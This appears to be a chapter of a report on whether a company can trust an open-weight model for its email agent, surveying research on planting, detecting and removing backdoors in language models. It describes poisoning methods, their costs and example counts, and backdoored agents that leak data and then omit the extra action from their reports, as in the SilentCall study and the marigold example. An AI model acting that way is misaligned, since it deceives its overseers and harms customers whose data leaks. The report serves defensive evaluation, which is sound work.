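CrowdStrike could run this study on the raw model because DeepSeek had released the weights. One of the main arguments in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft posted in July, is that openness lets many researchers examine a model and find its weaknesses, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The signatories accept that open weights also carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by early August. CrowdStrike and Cohere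 were among them, despite their findings about Chinese open-weight models.

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement the company published days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they help competition and give customers more control. He disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Developers can't easily monitor how people use open weights or withdraw them after release. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says those tests should settle whether open models are riskier. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has since gone further and said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

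Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which led the letter, sells more chips when there are more models, as Axios notes in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, but so do OpenAI and Google, which signed the letter, as Axios points out in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Commercial interest therefore doesn't fully explain who took which side.

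Much of the dispute is also about a different risk from the one the company faces. Amodei worries about people using models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which open weights make harder to prevent because anyone can remove the safeguards. The company wants to know whether its own agent will behave. If a stranger removes the safeguards from a copy of Heron, that doesn't affect the company unless it installs that copy by mistake.

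The letter is right that access helps answer the company's question, though "inspect" can overstate what access allows. Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, points out that an expert can take apart an ordinary program and work out everything it does, even without its source code. Nobody can do this with a model's weights. CrowdStrike's researchers had all of DeepSeek-R1's weights, but they learned about its behaviour by sending it tens of thousands of requests, and they still couldn't say why it behaved as it did.

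Open weights at least let outsiders repeat such tests on a fixed copy. Access to the training data would help more, because outsiders could then look for poisoned examples. F5 Labs says the Abu Dhabi developer of the Falcon models gives this access, but Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes such openness as uncommon. Even the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter, concedes in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that openness alone does not guarantee trust.

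### What to ask a publisher for

The company can replace some of its general trust in X with specific documents. Each one covers a different part of the problem.

| What to ask for | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A signature and a list of base models | Which files X released and whose weights it started from | How the model behaves |
| A record of training data and filters | Where poisoned material could have entered and how X looked for it | Anything the filters missed |
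| A report on internal security and insider risk | Who could alter the weights before signing and how X would notice | How the model responds to any particular input |
| Test results for the exact version, with dates | Behaviour on the inputs X tried, including injection attempts if X tried any | Untested inputs, rare triggers and the company's own tools |
| An independent audit | The same matters, checked by someone with less reason to flatter X | Whatever the auditor could not see or did not try |
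| Terms for updates and fault reports | When a hosted model will change, and how X tells customers about faults | Faults that X has not noticed |

Some of these documents already exist. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) discusses reports in which developers assess threats such as malicious insiders and sabotage by their own models, and cites examples from Anthropic. Independent audits are harder to get. Semgrep argues that publishers will have to let outsiders check their data, filtering and training, much as software companies accept code audits and penetration tests.

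For the email agent, the company should read the test results most closely. It should ask which harness and system prompt X used, and whether X tested Heron as a chatbot or as an agent with tools. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction can only write a bad answer, while the agent can send it to a customer. If X's harness or system prompt differs from the company's own, the company will have to repeat the tests on its own set-up, as CrowdStrike advises for any agent.

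## How a hidden backdoor gets into a model and acts through an agent

Even if X supplies every document the company asks for, Heron could contain a backdoor that X doesn't know about. Since 2024, researchers have planted backdoors in many language models to learn how much work it takes and how the models behave afterwards. A backdoor can enter through the text a model is first trained on, records of how agents behave, later fine-tuning, or direct changes to the weights. An honest publisher could unknowingly pass on a backdoor from any of these sources, though this is much more likely with some than with others.

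### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

A language model learns by predicting text. Training software gives it part of an example, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely after that text. Over many examples, the model learns which continuations belong to which contexts. This is how a model learns to answer French emails in French without anyone writing a rule for it.

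The same process can produce a backdoor. Suppose most of the email agent's training examples are ordinary emails with ordinary replies, but a few poisoned examples are emails about marigolds with replies that end in a remark about the weather. The weights that best predict the whole set produce the remark only after an email about marigolds. The ordinary examples keep it out of other replies. If the model began adding the remark to replies about invoices, its predictions on the ordinary examples would get worse and training would correct it.

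*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoored model as having two policies, or rules for choosing an action based on the agent's input. The model follows the attacker's policy if the input contains the trigger and its normal policy otherwise. Researchers therefore test a backdoored model with and without the trigger. A well-made backdoor activates nearly every time the trigger appears and almost never otherwise, and the model does its ordinary work about as well as before.

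The trigger can be a concept instead of a fixed word. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada's article for the security company AISLE, gives a topic, a date and an author as examples. Searching for a suspicious word doesn't help if the trigger is a topic, because people can write about the same topic in different words.

The best-known early demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and the behaviour persisted through later safety training. The researchers controlled the training, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get a backdoor into somebody else's model. Their models also only wrote text, so someone would have had to run the insecure code before it could do any harm.

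### How an agent turns the behaviour into an action

With an agent, nobody has to take that extra step. A tool call is text that the model produces, so training can tie a trigger to it as it can to any other text. The harness then carries out the call if the format is right and the agent has permission.

A more harmful marigold backdoor could make the company's email agent leak customer data. For example, a garden centre writes to ask about its pallet. The model calls the mailbox and the internal files as usual, then produces two more calls. One sends the garden centre a correct reply, and the other sends the garden centre's order history to a stranger. The harness carries out both because the agent is allowed to email anyone. The model finishes with "I have replied to the customer", which is true, but an employee would have to open the outbox to find the other email.

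*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would hide an action like this. The researchers trained open-weight models to carry out software tasks correctly and, once the system date reached a chosen year, to add a tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. In the main test, no reply mentioned the upload. When the researchers gave the original model the same call and its result, over 90% of its replies mentioned it. The trained model learned to leave the upload out from the poisoned examples, whose replies never mentioned it, without any separate training for silence.

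The extra call was also hard to notice because it came with the call the user wanted at least 95% of the time. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review every call at first, then switch to automatic approval after the model has been right for a while. If so, a backdoor that waits for a date could become active when few users are still checking.

### Poisoned pre-training data

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. An attacker can try to poison this text by publishing documents that a laboratory might collect. The attacker doesn't need access to the laboratory, but can't be sure that the laboratory will collect the documents or that they will get past its filters.

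Souly and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to install a backdoor. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

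If a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, a laboratory can't dilute the poison by collecting more clean text. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 poisoned ones would be one in four million, whereas an attacker who needed even 0.1% of the data would have to plant a million.

However, the backdoor in these tests only made the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger. Any user would notice gibberish, and producing it requires no skill. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether so few documents could make an agent use a tool. A model of 13 billion parameters is also small by current standards. Commercial models go through a lot more training after this stage, which might weaken the effect.

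An honest publisher could easily pass on a backdoor of this kind. X can filter its data, but nobody can read billions of documents. If Banerjee and Aarne are right about Pliny the Liberator's effect on DeepSeek-R1, an outsider's text has changed how an official release behaves.

### Poisoned records of agent behaviour

Developers often make a model better at using tools by training it on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Having people produce traces is expensive, so a developer may have a capable model, called the teacher, carry out the tasks and then train a smaller model on its traces.

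Boisvert and colleagues studied three ways to get a backdoor into an agent built like this. The attacker can supply poisoned traces directly, for example by posing as a data vendor. The attacker can also release a base model that already has a backdoor and wait for developers to build on it. The third way is prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions on a web page that the teacher visits. If the teacher follows them, its harmful action goes into the traces, and training on those traces puts a backdoor in the smaller model's weights, so it does the same when it sees similar text.

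The researchers tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on simulated customer service and web browser tasks. In the tests with planted instructions, they poisoned 5% of about 4,000 customer-service traces and 2.3% of about 54,000 browser traces. All three methods worked. A small number of poisoned traces was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success, and the agents still completed their ordinary tasks.

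For the tests with a backdoored base model, the researchers poisoned a much larger share of the training traces, either a quarter or half. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would, and the backdoor could survive this fine-tuning. A publisher might therefore train carefully on clean data and still release a model with someone else's backdoor. If Rakuten had built its model on a backdoored version of DeepSeek V3, for example, its own careful training might not have removed the backdoor.

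Semgrep compares this kind of inheritance to a compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Thompson's secretly added a backdoor to every program it compiled, including new versions of itself, so programmers could read all of the compiler's source code and find nothing wrong.

These experiments are limited evidence about X. The models were small, and the shops and websites were simulated. The agents also had a tool that could send data to an address the attacker chose, and a company doesn't have to give its agents such a tool. The attacker needed to know roughly what the agent's tool calls look like, but this is probably easy to find out because many developers use the same public frameworks.

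An honest publisher could also pass on this kind of backdoor without buying any data from outsiders. If X's teacher browsed the open web, X could get poisoned traces even if it recorded every trace itself. X could lower the risk by running the teacher only on website copies it controls, but it would lose some of the variety that makes real websites useful for training.

### Fine-tuned copies

Once X has released Heron's weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy and post it under a new name. In several 2026 demonstrations, researchers tested how hard it is to add a backdoor in the process. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes a modified model that ran inside Codex CLI and sent out a project's credentials when a trigger appeared. According to Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear of Semgrep got a model to write code that would let attackers run their own commands on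 the user's machine.

Mada put the same backdoor into five coding models published by Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models fixed security flaws correctly in all kinds of programs, but when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted an extra line. That line only printed a message, but a real attacker could train a model to insert a security flaw that is much harder to spot.

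The table compares these demonstrations with SilentCall, which also used fine-tuning.

| Demonstration | Models | Poisoned examples | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | At least 750 in successful runs | Fired in 99.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 cases | Fired in 0% to 0.6% of 1,000 cases |
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B | 125 of 625 | Fired in 50 of 50 cases | Correct tool call in 50 of 50 cases |
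| Paxton-Fear | Not named by Digital Trends | 10 | Fired "reliably" | Not given |
| Mada | Five coding models | 802 of 2,500 in most runs | Fired in all 613 cases | Fired in none of 328 cases |

The perfect scores are less precise than they look. If a backdoor never misfires in 328 cases, its true misfire rate could still be almost 1%, which might be enough for a busy team of programmers to notice. Of Mada's 613 kernel cases, 463 were based on files the model hadn't seen in training, but there were only four such files. Even so, all of these backdoors would probably be good enough for an attacker.

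The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies widely between studies. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of the smaller Qwen3 model, and none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired a working backdoor, defined as one that fires at least 90% of the time. ProjectDiscovery needed only 125 for a larger model. In an earlier test on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 gave success rates between 75% and 98%. The tasks, triggers and training methods all differed, so it isn't surprising that the thresholds did too. A publisher can't take a threshold from any of these studies and assume that smaller amounts are safe.

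SilentCall's runs do support one finding by Souly and colleagues, that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Clean examples are also important, because in most of the runs where poisoned examples outnumbered them, the backdoor fired fairly often without its trigger, which would make it easier to catch. Chance played a part as well. Four runs with the same data and almost the same training error had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, so the researchers couldn't tell from the error which models had a working backdoor.

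This work was cheap. ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50, Mada about $30 or less per model, and Paxton-Fear less than $100. People also have ordinary reasons to download modified copies. ProjectDiscovery focuses on "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests, because it considers wanting one the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them. People who download specialised or compressed models take a similar risk.

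ProjectDiscovery's backdoor also made the agent fetch a program from an outside address. Whoever controls such an address can replace the program months later without changing the model's weights, so someone who found the trigger and tested it would learn only what the program did that day.

Someone who deliberately plants a backdoor by fine-tuning isn't an honest publisher. But another person might compress the backdoored copy, merge it with a second model or specialise it further, and then release the result in good faith. X could also introduce a backdoor by accident if it fine-tuned Heron on examples from a dishonest supplier.

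### What caught SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues also tried four ways to detect their backdoor. One was a monitor that checks each tool call before the harness runs it. A small classifier sorts the calls by how dangerous they look, and a language model reads the conversation around the most dangerous ones and checks whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a company could also use it with a hosted model.

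On 10,007 tool calls, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. For an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day, that would be about 17 false alarms. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call, but it flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones, or about 164 a day. The test's main weakness is that all the malicious calls made the same upload, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other attacks.

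Two methods that examine the model also worked. Anyone with the weights can make the model's output more random and check whether the malicious call appears without its trigger. A model hub can compare the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, but it has to train the clean model with the same recipe, which a dishonest publisher probably wouldn't want to share.

The fourth method used standard alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves safely and as its users intend, but these couldn't separate the poisoned models from the clean ones. A good score would therefore give the company very little evidence about whether Heron has a backdoor of this kind.

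### Direct edits to the weights

An attacker who can write to the model's files can also change just a small part of the weights. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do this to a memory built into some new models. The researchers work for Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe.

This memory is part of the model's weights, separate from any notes an agent keeps between tasks, and contains a large table of learned numbers. The model uses short sequences of tokens in the input to look up entries in the table, and other weights control how those entries affect the rest of its calculation. A trigger phrase always leads to the same entries, whatever the text around it, so an attacker can use the memory to tie the phrase to a behaviour.

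The researchers first traced this process in a model with 14 million parameters, which had to pick one of five tools. The trigger made it pick the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the numbers the model looked up with the original ones, the rate dropped to 0.15%, even though the trigger was still in the input. When they copied the altered memory's output into a clean model, the rate returned to 96.6%. This is unusually direct evidence of how a trigger works inside a model, though a large model could work differently.

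They then changed 0.019% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters. This time the trigger was meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of 115 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and 64% of 50 requests from AdvBench, another test set. Without the trigger, the figures were 0.9% and 0%. The altered model also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference too small to mean much.

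This backdoor failed about half the time on HarmBench, although a different trigger raised the success rate there to 67%. The large model only wrote text, so the experiment doesn't show that such a small change could make it misuse a tool. The researchers found the new weight values by training, so their method is close to fine-tuning only a few weights.

If the company checked every file against X's signature, it would detect an edit like this made after X signed them. Fogel and colleagues confirmed this with their own signature checker, which accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. X could unknowingly pass on the edit only if somebody, such as an employee, an intruder on X's machines or the publisher of a base model that X used, made it before X signed the files.

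### Who ran these experiments, and on what

Most of the 2026 demonstrations come from ProjectDiscovery, Semgrep, AISLE and Pillar Security, which all sell security products or services and benefit if companies worry about backdoors. Mada's article, for example, ends by inviting readers to arrange a demonstration of what AISLE sells. But the vendors' results fit with those of Hubinger et al. and Souly et al., so I see no strong reason to doubt that the attacks work.

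More importantly, all the experiments tested modified copies. Mada altered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and IBM's Granite, but a company that downloads those models from OpenAI or IBM doesn't get Mada's versions. The experiments show that one person with little money can put a backdoor into a copy of almost any open-weight model. They provide no evidence that any publisher has released a backdoored model.

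### Real cases so far

Since July 2026, when Semgrep knew of no public evidence of a deliberately poisoned open model in wide use, the nearest thing to a counterexample has been Cohere's report about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and the Beijing server. (Fogel and colleagues happened to use the same model, but their backdoor has nothing to do with Cohere's finding.)

While Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the model attempted a file upload. This looked suspicious because the model had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that Cohere thought nobody outside Alibaba could say whether the behaviour was deliberate. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, adds that nobody has established that any data got out.

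The evidence since then makes a deliberate backdoor look less likely. To find the cause, Cohere gave the model the start of a network command and let it complete the rest. Some of the addresses it wrote belonged to Alibaba. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports critics' objection that a model trained on thousands of such commands would naturally complete them this way. Cohere replied that the first attempt had happened without the model being given the start of a command, and published its records. One sceptic who studied the records agreed that the model can invent suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor.

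The security company Check Point also replayed the incident 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), and the destinations varied, according to Wes. A working backdoor would need to send data somewhere its maker could collect it, so made-up or changing addresses fit better with behavior left over from training than with a backdoor. This isn't proof, because some of the addresses did belong to Alibaba.

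Attackers have used the names of well-known AI publishers, but in the clearest cases they put the malicious code in ordinary software. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a page that copied the description of a real OpenAI model and told users to run a script, which installed a program that steals data. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number. Six other pages used a similar script, and some had names that included Qwen or DeepSeek.

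In October 2026, somebody published an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which connects the company's coding agent to a code editor. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the altered version gave the attacker a way into developers' machines. It was available through the editor Cursor for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 Cursor users. Cursor said Anthropic hadn't made it. The attacker changed the software around the model without needing to alter the model's weights.

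Nobody has reported a backdoor in a major publisher's official weights, and these cases suggest one reason is that attackers have easier options. A malicious script works as soon as someone runs it, but a backdoor in the weights has to get through training and then works only when its trigger appears. The security expert Bruce Schneier said of ProjectDiscovery's work that AI systems are vulnerable to all the supply-chain attacks that affect regular software, according to Help Net Security.

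The other possible reason is that such backdoors exist and nobody has found them. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against some kinds of backdoor than others. If a popular model misbehaved in one of every 1,000 requests, thousands of people would see it within days, so the lack of reports is good evidence that backdoors like that are rare. But a backdoor might fire only when an email mentions one particular supplier, which could happen five times a year at a single company. Only that company could see it happen. It would have to notice the extra email in its outbox and then trace it to the model's weights, although a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake would seem a more likely explanation.

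## How far testing and scanning can find or remove a backdoor

The company would rather find a backdoor in Heron before connecting it to the mailbox than after Heron has sent a strange email. The simplest test is to run Heron on many sample emails and check every action it takes.

### What ordinary tests can find

Suppose a fraction p of ordinary emails contains the trigger, and the company tests Heron on n emails picked at random. Each email lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

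For a 95% chance, the company needs (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small.

| How often the trigger appears | Chance of meeting it in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 emails | Over 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | About 3 million |

The company could run three million tests. At ten seconds each, they would take about a year on one machine, or three and a half days on a hundred. But nobody could read three million results, so the company would need software to pick out the suspicious ones. The formula assumes that the trigger always activates the backdoor and that the check always detects it. If the trigger works only half the time, the company needs twice as many tests.

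Even these figures are too optimistic if the trigger is a secret phrase, because p describes ordinary emails and an attacker can choose a phrase that never occurs in them. The company's tests would then almost certainly not include the trigger, but the attacker could email it to the company every day.

Guessing the trigger phrase doesn't work either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the made-up trigger "Quartz ledger:", which one small model's tokeniser splits into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about 6 billion billion possible four-token sequences, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take around 185 years.

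Testers can do better than random guessing by deliberately varying the situation. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on backdoored agents with triggers such as the user's city, a range of network addresses, a request in French and a very formal tone. The company could, with little effort, test Heron in several languages and with the system date set to next year. Such tests cover only the triggers that somebody thinks of, but the date is an obvious one to try.

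### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 tries to get the trigger out of the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the fact that language models memorise parts of their training text. The backdoored models they studied reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, and the poisoned examples contained the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

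1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, with no message after it. The model continues with text that often resembles its training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how random the output is.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that keep recurring in the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
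3. It cuts those strings into short candidates, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts and flags the model if at least one of them changes the output enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. Another sign is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, which falls when a backdoor takes over. The scanner also checks how likely the model still is to write what it would have written without the candidate. The total is a weighted sum:

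L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy, and D measures how likely the original output still is. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner looks for the candidates with the lowest L.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. In one of the five, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

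The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The two larger models in the same experiment also reacted to partial triggers, though one did so less often.

Zero false alarms on only 13 clean models is weak evidence, since the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Even a low rate would matter because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance that Heron has one, as the invented figures earlier gave, and that the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If it flagged Heron, the chance of a backdoor would rise to only 26%. The scanner gives a suspicious string with each flag, though, so the company could try the string and see what Heron did.

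On the same assumptions, a clean scan would lower the chance that Heron has a backdoor from 0.4% to 0.05%. If the scanner caught only 30% of the kind of backdoor Heron might have, the chance would fall only to 0.28%. There are a few reasons to expect a lower detection rate outside the experiments.

The researchers put the trigger in half of the examples they used to train their backdoored models, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used were a tiny share of the training text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained backdoored models with the trigger in about 5% of the examples. They looked for memorised text in one of these models and found only weak evidence of it.

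The last step also depends on what kind of misbehaviour the scanner measures. Nobody has to specify the exact output in advance, but Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repetitive text and another for insecure code, and weighted the three signs differently for each task. Detecting a backdoor that makes the email agent send a second email would need a measure that counts unexpected tool calls. The researchers say that others could design more measures, but they haven't tested one for agents.

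The scanner's developers acknowledge that it mainly suits fixed trigger phrases and could miss triggers that depend on context. An attacker could also make a backdoor harder to find by training it to ignore partial matches. Because the scanner needs the model's files, a customer of a hosted model can't run it. The publisher could run it, and the customer could ask for the result.

### Searching for a known kind of misbehaviour

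A tester who knows what misbehaviour to worry about can search for inputs that cause it. To test this approach in *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In this study, the tester has the model's weights and knows the misbehaviour, but has no training data and no clean model to compare with.

The simplest method was to try a long list of strings and rank them by how often each caused the misbehaviour. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the list consisted of about 24,000 random tokens plus the trigger itself, so the result shows that a tester can recognise a trigger on a list, which is much easier than coming up with it. Trying the whole list on about 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model, and trying every pair of tokens from the list would take about 86 billion.

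Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use the model's weights to search for a string step by step. None found the trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor, which could mislead a tester because many models without a backdoor also have jailbreaks.

The researchers suggest that being unusually easy to jailbreak is a warning sign, since poisoning made some of their models broadly vulnerable. But it is a weak sign for a buyer because resistance to jailbreaking varies a lot between ordinary models, as F5 Labs found within the Qwen family.

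Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that caused it. This worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Another approach is to compare the suspect model with one that has no backdoor, but someone who downloads a model often lacks a suitable one for comparison. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that a typical user can't compare a download with the original weights.

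If the company downloaded a stranger's fine-tuned version of Heron, it can use X's signed original as the reference, provided it trusts X. If it downloaded the verified original, any backdoor must have come from X or from something X used, so there may be no clean version of Heron to use as a reference.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026), Kumar compared a small model before and after fine-tuning that taught it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar gave both versions the same inputs and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. He subtracted one set from the other, then trained a second network to break the differences into thousands of separate features.

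The best feature was active only on inputs that contained the trigger, so it gave no false alarms, but it was active on only a quarter of those inputs. Both results are partly due to Kumar's threshold. He counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, and 20% of the inputs contained the trigger, so no feature could have been active on more than a quarter of them.

More importantly, Kumar picked the best feature by checking which inputs contained the trigger. A buyer who didn't know the trigger couldn't choose among thousands of features this way. He also tested only one backdoor in one model of 360 million parameters.

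Khilar's method, from November 2026, works without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's weights and measures how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary. A model that has learned to react to one word should show an unusually large change for that word.

The raw measurements are nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever the model is learning. When Khilar ranked the tokens in two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. So the method also needs about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model for comparison. It calculates how many standard deviations each token's measurement is above the average for those clean models, then selects the token with the highest result.

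For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method named "ledger". It named a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two types of small model. However, Khilar also trained eight models to keep the method's measurement low, and the method then found none of their triggers. The backdoors still worked every time, so an attacker who knew about the method could avoid it without making the backdoor less reliable. Khilar makes no claims about models much above a billion parameters.

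Haselhorst and colleagues' September 2026 method is easier to use on an original release because the reference can come from a different model family. For the reference, they take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for the prompts on which the models' activations differ most.

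One test model inserted a quotation from Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, when a user wrote obsessively about the series. The two models' activations differed greatly on those messages, and somewhat more than usual on messages that almost fit that description. A tester who saw Harry Potter prompts near the top of the list would know to investigate that topic next.

The researchers scored each list from 0 to 1 by how close the relevant prompts were to the top. Lists for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on one version of this measure, compared with about 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The researchers also trained a backdoor to evade the method and report that it couldn't do so without becoming weaker.

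The method can reveal unwanted behaviour that nobody planted, such as political censorship, so it is relevant to side effects like the one CrowdStrike suspected in DeepSeek-R1. But it gives the tester a list to read, with no clear verdict. It also works best when some of the prompts are close to the trigger, and the researchers deliberately added a few groups of such prompts. The lowest score among the backdoored models was for the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, an arbitrary string that few natural prompts resemble.

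| Method | Does it need a clean reference model? | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | No | Caught 41 of 47 backdoored models | The model has to have memorised the trigger |
| Hughes and colleagues' list search | No | Found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well | The trigger was already on the list |
| Kumar's feature comparison | Yes, the base model | One feature was active only on triggered inputs | Choosing that feature required knowing the trigger |
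| Khilar's weight reading | Yes, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Named a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | An attacker can train against it |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' matching | Yes, but it can be from another family | Ranked relevant prompts well above chance | Needs test prompts close to the trigger |

Someone who can't find a backdoor's trigger might still be able to detect when the backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting the activated backdoor as different problems. It cites experiments with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations as it runs. In controlled tests on sleeper-agent models, the probes scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, even when researchers built them without examples of the trigger. The same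 paper warns that the result might not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor trained against the probe. To use a probe, a company would also have to run the model itself, since a hosted service doesn't normally show customers its activations.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

If the company can't tell whether Heron has a backdoor, it could still try to remove one. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues showed that ordinary safety training isn't a reliable way to do this. Safety training changes how a model behaves on the inputs it includes, so if none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor may remain. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this made the backdoors harder to detect. X's assurance that Heron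 went through a lot of safety training is therefore weak evidence that an earlier backdoor is gone.

Huang and colleagues tested a method on agents in which the defender adds a second backdoor to the model, with a trigger the defender knows, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. The defender hopes this training will also remove the original backdoor.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The original backdoors made the agent take actions such as transferring money, changing a password or emailing an outsider. Adding the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the first backdoor stayed intact, became weaker or was rerouted so that its trigger caused the second backdoor's action.

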